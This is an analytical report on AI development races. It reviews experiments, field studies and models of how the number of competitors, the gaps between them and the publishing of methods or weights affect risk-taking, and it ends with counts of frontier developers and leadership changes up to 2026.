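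An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in that round, whatever the rival did. Only players who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings, and the risk grew with the share of their moves that were unsafe. For a player who made only unsafe moves, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent versions. In a 10 percent version added later, they chose it 64 percent of the time.

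They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one (own calculation).

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, for example from a 50 to a 57 percent chance (own calculation). This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. Among players who had just moved unsafely, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to take another risk.

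The players' own choices created the gap between them. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who like taking risks tend to end up in front. This could make leaders look more reckless than they would if position alone affected their choices, and hide some of the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their results as associations, not causal effects. An experimenter could avoid this problem by randomly giving some players a head start.

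The rules of the game also give laggards a reason to be reckless that is unrelated to catching up. A player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so each unsafe move earns an extra 1.4 points without risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who is certain to win loses about 7 points on average with each unsafe move (own calculation). In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a laggard that causes a disaster suffers too.

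This experiment provides some evidence about closeness, since the gap varied during play, but none about the number of competitors, which was always two.

### Larger races between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* extends the same game to three, four and five companies, but only language models play these larger versions. It compares people with models only in the two-player game, using the 340 players from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment and 420 records of play by seven models.

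Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but responded to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it barely predicted what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied much more than most models. A clustering program sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play, all of which occurred among the people, while every record of Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. Language models are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave in a larger race.

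The larger races used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each playing against copies of itself. There were 180 races, ten for each combination of model, number of companies and level of risk. The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe move and what a company earns in a round (own calculations from the paper's payoff rule).

| Companies | Earnings per round if all are safe | Earnings per round if all are unsafe | GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves |
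|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | no matched test | no matched test |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined, but other things changed along with the number of companies. The companies share an income of 4 points in each round, and each safe company spends 1 point on precautions. If all of them are safe, each company gains a little in a round with three companies but loses a little with five. The prize stays at 100 points, so it matters more relative to each company's income from the rounds. The models also had to read longer instructions. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of the extra rivals or been mistaken for one.

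Unsafe choices may increase most when the number of companies goes from two to three. In separate two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move about 14 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55 percent (averages calculated for this report across the three risk levels). For GPT-5.4-nano, adding a third company would then mean a rise of almost 30 percentage points. But the two sets of races were not designed to match, so the rise may have some other cause.

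The larger races also show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63 percent when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. *Humans Are More Diverse* suggests that the reversal occurs because companies that take more risks get ahead, which also made the effect of falling behind hard to measure in the experiment with people.

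It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The models in the larger races may have done better or worse.

### Spending in groups of two, four and nine

Experiments on other kinds of contest have better isolated the effect of the number of competitors. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) tested the prediction that as more players join a lottery contest, each spends less but the group spends more in total.

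Lim and colleagues ran nine sessions with 12 to 22 people in each, three sessions for each group size. In each of ten rounds, each player had 1,200 tokens and could spend them on a chance to win 1,000 tokens, worth $10. The groups differed only in the number of players, since the prize and budgets were the same in every group and all players started level.

In equilibrium, each player would spend 250 tokens in a group of two, 188 in a group of four and 99 in a group of nine. People actually spent more than this in groups of every size, and average spending per person did not differ significantly between group sizes. Groups of nine spent an average combined total of $29.35 competing for a $10 prize, or about 326 tokens per player. Players in these groups lost an average of about 215 tokens a round (own calculations).

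In larger groups, more people spent little or nothing while others spent a lot, a change that the averages don't show. People in larger groups were also worse at learning from experience. When players in pairs changed their spending, 65 percent of the changes were in the direction that would have earned more against the rival's last choice. In groups of nine, only 49 percent were, which is no better than chance. The best choice in a typical group of nine was to spend nothing, because the other eight together spent more than twice the value of the prize.

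Earlier experiments mostly found that people spend less when they have more rivals. Lim and colleagues suggest that one reason their result differed is that people in one earlier experiment had to choose their spending for several group sizes side by side, which may have prompted them to think that the number should matter. Each person in Lim and colleagues' experiment saw only one group size. AI developers are perhaps more like these players, since each developer is in only one race, but they also have far more at stake and more time to think.

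If developers behave like these players, extra rivals discourage them less than theory predicts, and a crowded race would attract much more total investment. The experiment does not show whether developers would also be less careful, because the players could choose only how much to spend.

### Programming contests with up to 20 rivals

When rivals join, the frontier could advance faster even if most labs become less productive, because the frontier depends on the best lab and not the average one. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, looked for both effects in programming contests run by the company TopCoder. Participants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The organisers divided the hundreds of entrants into virtual rooms of no more than 20 people, and entrants competed within their room for prizes and rankings. All the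 rooms in a division worked on the same problems, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem in rooms of different sizes. Their data cover 9,661 contests and 645 problems. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random.

Scores were lower in rooms with more competitors, for good and bad programmers alike. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to people trying less hard when they are less likely to win. But the best score fell less than the others, because each extra person made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution.

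Which effect was stronger depended on the type of problem. When a problem belonged to one familiar area, such as sorting, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of an extra attempt, so having more competitors made the winning entry worse. Having more competitors improved the winning entry when a problem required people to combine several areas and left more doubt about the best approach.

Building much more capable AI is probably closer to the uncertain kind of problem. If so, extra labs could bring a dangerous system sooner even if each lab puts in less effort. But labs that read the same research and try the same approach would add fewer independent attempts than programmers working alone in a virtual room.

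The contests provide little evidence about carelessness because a TopCoder score combines speed and accuracy. The points available for a problem fall as time passes, and a program has to pass automatic tests, so a lower score could mean slower work or more mistakes. Participants could also earn points by finding errors in their rivals' programs, an incentive to check one another's work that AI developers may not have.

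### Why the best competitors respond differently

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) examined 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests with random assignment to rooms. Most contestants did worse when there were more competitors, but the most skilled did better. The way rooms were filled matters for interpreting this difference. Each programmer added at random could be much better, much worse or about as good as those already in the room, so a larger room had more competitors and was also more likely to contain a close rival for the best of them.

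*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers a theoretical explanation. Extra entrants lower everyone's chance of winning, but they also raise the performance a top contestant can expect from its best rival, so the top contestant has to work harder to stay ahead.

Strong and weak contestants can have very different chances of winning the same contest. In an invented example, the most skilled contestant always wins, and each rival's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The table shows the chance that a contestant is better than all its rivals (own calculations).

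| Rivals | Contestant better than 50% of people | Contestant better than 95% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 6% | 81% |
| 19 | almost 0% | 38% |

The strong contestant can expect to beat a single rival without much effort. Against 19 rivals, it faces serious competition, while the average contestant has almost no hope of winning. Although both face the same number of rivals, only the strong contestant is likely to be in a close race for first place.

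The best programmers' response is more relevant to AI, because the leading labs determine how fast the frontier moves. That response seems to depend largely on how close their rivals are in skill. If nine weak programmers joined a room, and everyone could see they were weak, the best programmer would have no more reason to hurry than before. TopCoder showed participants their rivals' skill ratings, so a researcher could in principle test this by comparing rooms of equal size with different skill gaps between the top programmers.

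### Garages that pass dirty cars

Programmers in these contests had few ways to cut corners at other people's expense, but garages that test vehicle emissions have an obvious one, which is to pass cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State and measured competition by the number of other testing facilities nearby.

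Testing facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. This supports Bennett and colleagues' explanation that competition encourages leniency because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. Rules limited what facilities could charge for a test, which made it hard to compete on price.

Suppose a regular customer is worth $300 to a garage, and a failed test drives away 10 percent of customers when the garage has few rivals and 30 percent when it has many. Honestly failing a car then costs the garage $30 on average in the first case and $90 in the second. The garage therefore has a stronger reason to cheat when it has many rivals, even if none of them cheat.

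This is one of the few large studies that link the number of competitors to a breach of safety rules. But "nearby" refers to distance on a map, which differs from closeness in a race. Any new garage in the state adds a competitor, but one across the street gives customers an almost perfect substitute, while one 50 miles away hardly affects anyone's choice. The study therefore counts only rivals that are close substitutes for customers, much as a count of frontier developers includes only labs close to the leader, so it can't show what distant rivals would do.

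Garages also did not choose their locations at random. Places with many testing facilities may differ in other ways that affect whether cars pass, so the relationship is weaker evidence of causation than random assignment like TopCoder's would provide.

### Credit ratings when a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, grew from a small competitor into a large one. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's market share between industries and over time to measure competition in corporate bond ratings.

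Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings, which matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and were worse at predicting which borrowers would default. One of several possible explanations Becker and Milbourn offer is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation for accuracy if competition reduces the future profits it can expect from that reputation.

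In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result. They argue that unobserved differences between industries affected both Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Once they allowed for these differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their result is mainly about closer competition rather than the number of competitors. Fitch had existed for decades, but it went from a distant third to a serious alternative to the other two agencies. It grew partly by merging with smaller agencies, such as Duff & Phelps in 2000, which left fewer agencies in a closer contest. Counting all the agencies would have suggested that competition was falling, even though the number of major ones rose from two to three.

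### Scientists who race to publish

Garages and rating agencies compete to please customers, while AI developers in the race models compete to be first. The best comparison is science, where most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with technical measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure both how fast a team worked and how good its result was.

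They estimated how important each protein would have seemed before anyone had solved its structure. The more important proteins attracted more competition, and researchers solved their structures faster but at lower quality. One might have expected higher quality, since scientists have more reason to take care over important work.

Important proteins might be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are funded to solve many structures and care less about publishing first. The relationship between importance and poor quality was weaker for these groups. This suggests that the race for credit, and not just the difficulty of the proteins, caused much of the loss of quality.

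The number of rivals and how close they are to finishing both affect a scientist's decision to wait. In an invented example, a scientist could improve a structure by working on it for another month, but would lose 40 percent of the credit if a rival published first. Each rival that is close to finishing has a 5 percent chance of publishing during that month. The average loss from waiting is 2 percent of the credit with one such rival and 7.4 percent with four. If the four rivals have only just started and can't finish within the month, the scientist loses no credit by waiting (own calculations).

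Extra rivals therefore add to the pressure in this kind of race, but only if they are close enough to finish soon. Hill and Stein's data do not separate the effect of having more rivals from the effect of having closer ones. A protein that attracts more teams is also more likely to have two teams that are nearly level, and teams that deposit the same structure at about the same time are close rivals by definition.

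### How much of this applies to AI developers?

Customers in the markets for emissions tests and credit ratings wanted leniency and knew when they got it. AI users may likewise prefer fewer restrictions, and a lab that adds more may lose them to a rival. But few customers would want a higher chance of catastrophe, and most could not tell whether a lab had skipped precautions against one. These markets are therefore a better guide to how competition affects the restrictions users notice than to how it affects precautions inside a lab.

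The evidence on garages and rating agencies may be most useful as a warning about AI evaluators. If AI developers can choose and pay the firms that check their systems, those firms are in much the same position. More evaluators could then make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one, even if the number of developers stays the same. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to developers.

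The race to solve protein structures is closer to an AI race because teams are rewarded for speed itself, and outsiders may not notice when a team's work gets worse. But a poor structure does limited harm, and another team can later produce a better one. An AI lab that knows its mistakes could be irreversible may be more careful than a scientist whose mistakes can be corrected.

None of these experiments and field studies involved a catastrophe that would harm all the competitors. A garage that passes a dirty car in an emissions test pollutes air that everyone breathes, but its share of the damage is too small to affect its decision. In Gan's main model, each of two or three labs has a substantial effect on the total danger, which could make the labs more cautious than the garages. An experiment could test this by letting one player's unsafe moves wipe out everyone's earnings and comparing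 groups of different sizes.

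## What decides whether published methods add competitors or narrow gaps?

In most of these field studies, having more competitors also meant having closer ones. Similarly, when an AI lab publishes how it builds and trains its systems, its rivals can catch up and new groups may be able to join the race. Which effect is larger depends mostly on who has the computing power to use the methods, and on how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous.

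### From shared algorithms to more competitors

Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. He argues that openness removes one of the main differences between AI developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Their capabilities are then more alike, so the last stages of the race are closer. He also concludes that more actors would have AI near the state of the art.

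The claim that published methods add competitors needs more assumptions than the claim that they narrow gaps. If published methods help the second lab catch up with the first, the race becomes closer without gaining a competitor. The number of competitors rises only if some developers outside the leading group already have or can get enough computing power and data, lack only the algorithms, and are able to use what they read. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, and that firms do original research partly to build the skills they need to keep up. Some of any increase in the number of developers near the frontier may also come from developers that were already in the race and have moved closer.

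Bostrom's discussion of small research groups gives a better reason to expect new entrants. If nobody publishes, each group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large groups. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of making a particular discovery in a given period, and a group of ten has a 63 percent chance. If AGI takes five discoveries, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to make all five. If four are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to make the last one (own calculations from Bostrom's formula).

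Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power. It applies best if hardware is already plentiful and only one idea is missing. A small group could then win the race, so publication would add real competitors.

The date of publication also matters. If advanced AI is still far off, methods published today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them does little to narrow the gaps between competitors at that stage. Bostrom considers whether a project could start open and become secretive later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

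### An example with thirteen developers

An invented example can separate the two effects. Suppose a developer's effective capability is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The leader has 100 units of computing power and an efficiency of 4, its rival has 80 units and an efficiency of 2, and a third lab has 30 units and an efficiency of 1. Ten small groups each have 1 unit and an efficiency of 1. The leader then publishes its methods, and everyone reaches an efficiency of 4. The table shows the results (own calculations).

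| Developer | Capability before | Capability after | Leader's multiple before | Leader's multiple after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 160 | 320 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Third lab | 30 | 120 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Each small group | 1 | 4 | 400 | 100 |

If each developer's capability doubles every six months, publication cuts the leader's lead over its rival from about eight months to about two (own calculation). Before publication, the leader could have done the six months of control work in Bostrom's example and stayed ahead. After publication, the rival would overtake it about four months before that work was finished.

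The change in the number of competitors depends on who counts as a competitor. If a competitor must be within a factor of five of the leader, the number rises from two to three after publication. If the cut-off is a factor of 20, there are three both before and after. If a capability of 4 is enough to be dangerous, the number of developers that can build a dangerous system rises from three to 13. If the dangerous level is 5, none of the small groups reaches it.

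Publication cannot shrink the leader's advantage below a factor of 1.25, because the leader still has more computing power. If the rival had 120 units instead of 80, publication would put it ahead, with a capability of 480 to the leader's 400. A lab that leads because of its methods therefore has much more to lose from publishing than one that leads because of its chips.

It also matters who publishes. If the rival publishes its methods and the leader does not, the small groups and the third lab reach an efficiency of 2. The leader already has better methods, so it is still 2.5 times as capable as its rival. But the small groups' capability doubles to 2, and if that is enough to be dangerous, publication adds ten dangerous developers without narrowing the leader's lead.

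### Is the danger at the frontier or at a fixed level?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A small group with one hundredth of the leader's capability has almost no chance of winning, so publishing methods affects this kind of risk mainly by narrowing the gap between the leading teams.

Misuse is different because a system that can help someone design a biological weapon is dangerous even if better systems exist. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 14 percent with three developers and 49 percent with 13 (own calculation).

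Even when a danger arises at a fixed level of capability, the gap can matter if the leaders can use their better systems for defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that a leader could find security holes in software before others exploit them with weaker systems. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The number of developers above the dangerous level therefore matters most where attack is easier than defence.

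The need for computing power is also a weaker barrier to some dangers than to others. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose systems that need a lot of computing power, but they mention specialised biological models as a possible exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year. If a dangerous system needed that little, small groups might lack only the methods to build it.

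### Progress that everyone shares

Pilz and colleagues study what happens as better algorithms and chips make AI training cheaper. Training a system to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders as well.

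In the example, suppose everyone has reached an efficiency of 4 and someone then publishes an advance that doubles it to 8. The small groups' capability rises from 4 to 8, so they can build systems they couldn't build before. But the leader goes from 400 to 800 and its rival from 320 to 640, so the leader is still 1.25 times as capable. New advances that everybody shares add competitors at any fixed level of capability without narrowing the leader's relative lead. Publication narrowed the gap earlier because the others were catching up on methods the leader already had.

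Small developers can take years to reach the leader's present level. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image classification about every nine months, and that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If both trends applied to AI in general, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present performance in about three and a half years (own calculation). In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many smaller groups can copy a new capability the "critical period". They suggest that governments and leading companies use it to prepare defences.

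This analysis assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods and that nobody's budget changes. But leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. If the leader in the example doubled its computing power after publishing and its rival did not, the leader would again be 2.5 times as capable as its rival, which would cancel publication's effect on the gap.

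Shared progress can also narrow gaps if extra capability becomes less useful as capability grows. Suppose a system with capability E can do a share E/(E + 10) of all useful tasks. A small group with a capability of 4 can do 29 percent of them, and the leader, at 400, can do 98 percent. If everyone's capability rises a hundredfold, the small group can do 98 percent and the leader nearly 100 percent. The gap falls from 69 percentage points to about two, although the leader still has 100 times as much capability (own calculations).

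A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts this kind of convergence. It argues that each extra dollar spent on training brings less improvement, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the performance of the best. Pilz and colleagues agree that this could happen but note that a small advantage can still be decisive when AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading. The same might be true in a race for military or commercial dominance, so two labs whose systems do equally well on most tasks might not be equally likely to win.

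### Methods that need a large computer

The example also assumes that a published method helps everyone equally. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that improve efficiency at any scale from those that help much more when used with a lot of computing power. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, places the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, in the second group and reports that it made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. Other methods in that group brought little benefit in tests or even made results worse, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that some advances help only at scale.

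If the leader's methods work only for labs with at least 30 units of computing power, publishing them still cuts the leader's advantage over its rival from 2.5 to 1.25. But the small groups stay at a capability of 1, and the number of developers at or above 4 stays at three. A method that makes training with little computing power more efficient, but that large labs have no use for, would help small groups reach a fixed capability level without changing the gap between the leader and its rival.

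### Why a developer might not enter

Being able to compete does not mean that a developer will choose to. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice as a contest in which everyone pays for research but only the winner gets a prize, worth 1. If a team invests x and the others invest X in total, its chance of winning is

ax/(b + x + X).

Here a is the team's highest possible chance of success with its present technology, and b is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs c. In the basic version, every team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. It breaks even when its chance of winning equals its costs, cx, which happens when

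x + X = a/c − b.

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side the team's competition coefficient. It is the most that all the teams together can invest before this team starts to lose money. The team with the highest coefficient invests up to that amount, which is more than any other team's coefficient, so the others stay out. Several teams can take part only if they are tied for the highest coefficient.

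That result is less extreme if the leader wants profit more than victory, because the leader then invests less and leaves room for a follower that is close enough. The table shows what happens when a follower's technology improves, for example because the leader publishes its methods. Both teams face a difficulty of 2 and a cost of 0.05 per unit, and the leader's highest possible chance of success is 60 percent. The follower still maximises its chance of winning (own calculations from Naudé and Dimitri's formulas).

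| Follower's highest possible chance of success | Follower's coefficient | Follower invests | Leader invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The follower stays out at 20 percent and enters at 30 percent. The narrower gap adds a competitor, even though the follower already existed and could have invested at any time. In the last row, the follower is as good as the leader and invests so much that the leader can no longer make a profit and drops out. The number of competitors therefore goes from one to two and back to one as the technological gap closes. The leader's exit depends on the two teams having different aims, so it is a less general result than the follower's entry.

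Publication may leave other obstacles in place. If the follower has the leader's technology but pays twice as much for each unit of research, perhaps because it can't get the best chips, its coefficient is 4 instead of 10 (own calculation). The follower would still enter against a leader that wants profit, but not against one that is determined to win.

Openness could also make winning less valuable. Bostrom points out that firms may invest less in research if they can't keep the profits from their ideas. Suppose publication raises the follower's highest possible chance of success from 20 to 40 percent. If it also cuts the value of the prize by more than 62.5 percent, the follower stays out after all (own calculation).

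Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so hard to build. They supported this in 2018 by noting that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. OpenAI was not among the three, so patents were a poor guide to who would lead the race. Their model supports the narrower conclusion that the number of serious competitors depends partly on how far behind the followers are. If published methods narrow the gaps between developers, they may therefore attract new developers later, when investors see that a follower has a real chance.

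### When publication could slow everyone down

Bostrom expects openness to make it harder for a leader to pause. Gan finds the opposite in an ideal case where every lab immediately publishes every capability finding. In Gan's model, the three identical labs then use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent. The takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. A common rule that sets the best speed for the labs as a group gives the same result.

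Publication has this effect partly because a lab's findings help its rivals as much as they help the lab, so it can no longer improve its chance of winning the prize by working faster. This removes most of the pressure to hurry, which alone would lower the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent.

The remaining reduction comes from how each lab weighs the danger. In an ordinary race, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the extra hazard from its own system. When all three labs share one frontier, each provides a third of the research. If one lab does a little more, the arrival date moves forward and the hazard rises, each by a third as much as if all three did more. The lab therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportions as the whole industry would.

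Both of Gan's races have three level labs, but the danger is far lower when no lab can pull ahead. In Bostrom's example, a lab that pauses falls behind because its rival keeps to itself what it learns in the meantime. In Gan's ideal case, the lab that pauses receives all of its rival's findings and stays level. If a single publication brought the labs level and secrecy followed, it would have the same effect as in Bostrom's example, because each lab could still gain a lead by hurrying.

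Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of the ideal:

- Labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. With Gan's numbers, a lab that is six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent (own calculation).
- Labs keep some research private, and they have a reason to hurry with that part.
- Foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Gan's model leaves them out, but publication could narrow a country's lead over them while it removes the race at home. Publishing only to domestic labs would require some way to keep foreign ones out.

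The answer also depends on two of Gan's assumptions, that labs have equal computing power and that they always arrive together. In the example with 13 developers, the leader is still 1.25 times as capable as its rival when both have the same methods, so a lab could still win the prize by having more chips. Labs might then race to buy chips rather than to find better algorithms.

Gan also assumes that all the labs care equally about a catastrophe. Suppose instead that one of the three ignores the danger and spends 95 percent of its computing power on capability research, while the other two spend none, for an average of about 32 percent. Gan's results put the probability of catastrophe at 66 percent for an average of 25 percent and at 75 percent for an average of 50 percent, so the risk would be about 70 percent (own calculation). With a shared frontier, one reckless lab raises the risk for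 everyone, and the other two can't slow it down by doing less.

### Publishing methods and releasing weights

A lab can also release a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. With open weights, others can run and modify the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues describe this as a way around the computing power barrier, and cite Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 as an example. They also stress that a release is irreversible. A company can add safeguards or withdraw access later if people use its model only through its own servers, but it can't recall weights that others have copied.

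Published methods show others how to build a system, while open weights give them a finished one. The table compares the two in the example with 13 developers, assuming that the small groups can afford to run the leader's model and that nobody can work out the leader's methods from its weights (own calculations).

| What the leader makes public | Developers able to build a system with a capability of 4 | Best system a small group can run | Leader's advantage over its rival in building new systems |
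|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2.5 times |
| Its methods | 13 | 4 | 1.25 times |
| Its weights | 3 | 400 | 2.5 times |

Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is much worse for misuse than publishing the methods, because it gives every small group a system as good as the leader's. But publishing the methods does more to help a rival catch up in the race to build the next system. The rival can reuse the methods for later systems, while the released model becomes outdated when the leader builds a better one.

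The difference is smaller in practice if developers can use a released model to speed up their own research or produce training data, because the release could then also help the rival build its next system. And if many groups build on the same model, counting them overstates how many are independent. Bostrom warns that AI systems based on the same design may all have the same flaw in their controls, and that openness makes this more likely because it lets labs reuse one another's code.

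## How have the number of frontier developers and the gaps between them changed, and how much is due to publication?

Many more companies build language models than in 2023, and the leaders are closer together than when GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. The number of developers near the frontier has grown much less than the total, and by some counts it hasn't grown at all. Published methods have helped followers, but so have chips, money, training on other companies' models, and hiring. There isn't enough evidence to say how much of the change each explains.

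### How many developers are near the frontier?

The OECD's count of all language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453, so the average per developer rose from about two to about ten (own calculation). The number of developers at the economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and the eight include big technology companies and AI specialists from the United States and China. A place on that frontier depends on price as well as capability, so the rise doesn't show that eight companies could overtake the leader.

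The number of frontier developers, counted by capability alone, rose very suddenly in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had a model above 50 on this index in early June. By July 17, six labs did, as Z.ai, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta and Moonshot had joined them.

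None of the four was a new competitor, since all had released models long before. They improved until they passed a fixed threshold, which gets easier as the whole field advances. The number of developers above such a threshold would eventually rise even if every gap between developers stayed the same.

A cut-off that moves with the leader avoids this problem. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows how far each developer's best model was behind the leader in mid-June 2026 (own calculations from Epoch AI's scores).

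| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

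At least seven developers were within ten points of the leader when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and seven were in June 2026. By then, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI had fallen more than ten points behind, while Meta and Z.ai were within ten. The number within five points fell from at least three to two (own calculations). The scores can be off by several points, and Moonshot only just qualifies on both dates, so these counts may be wrong by one or two. Even so, they show nothing like the growth in the OECD's figures.

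Fewer developers now have models at the very top of the ranking. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, lists the top five models each July on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Three developers had a model in the top five in 2023, four in 2024, three in 2025 and two in 2026 (own count). In 2026 Anthropic had four places and Meta had one. A top-five list understates competition, because one company can fill several places with versions of the same model and push out a rival that is only slightly worse.

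The 2023 list also included Guanaco-33B, which academics made by adapting an open-weight model from Meta. No academic model appears in the lists for the next three years. Open weights let a small group get near the top when the field was young, but that no longer seems possible.

### How long does a lead last?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index from then until June 2026, and half of them led for about seven weeks or less. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

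The leading developer changes less often than the leading model, because developers often replace their own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days (own calculation). Globaia, a group that visualises global data, counts 12 changes of leading developer in Epoch AI's data since GPT-4, or roughly one every three and a half months (own calculation).

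Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. The table shows the gap between the two best developers on dates when one of them released an important model (own calculations from Epoch AI's scores).

| Date | Leader | Second-placed developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Google | OpenAI | 3.0 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.3 |
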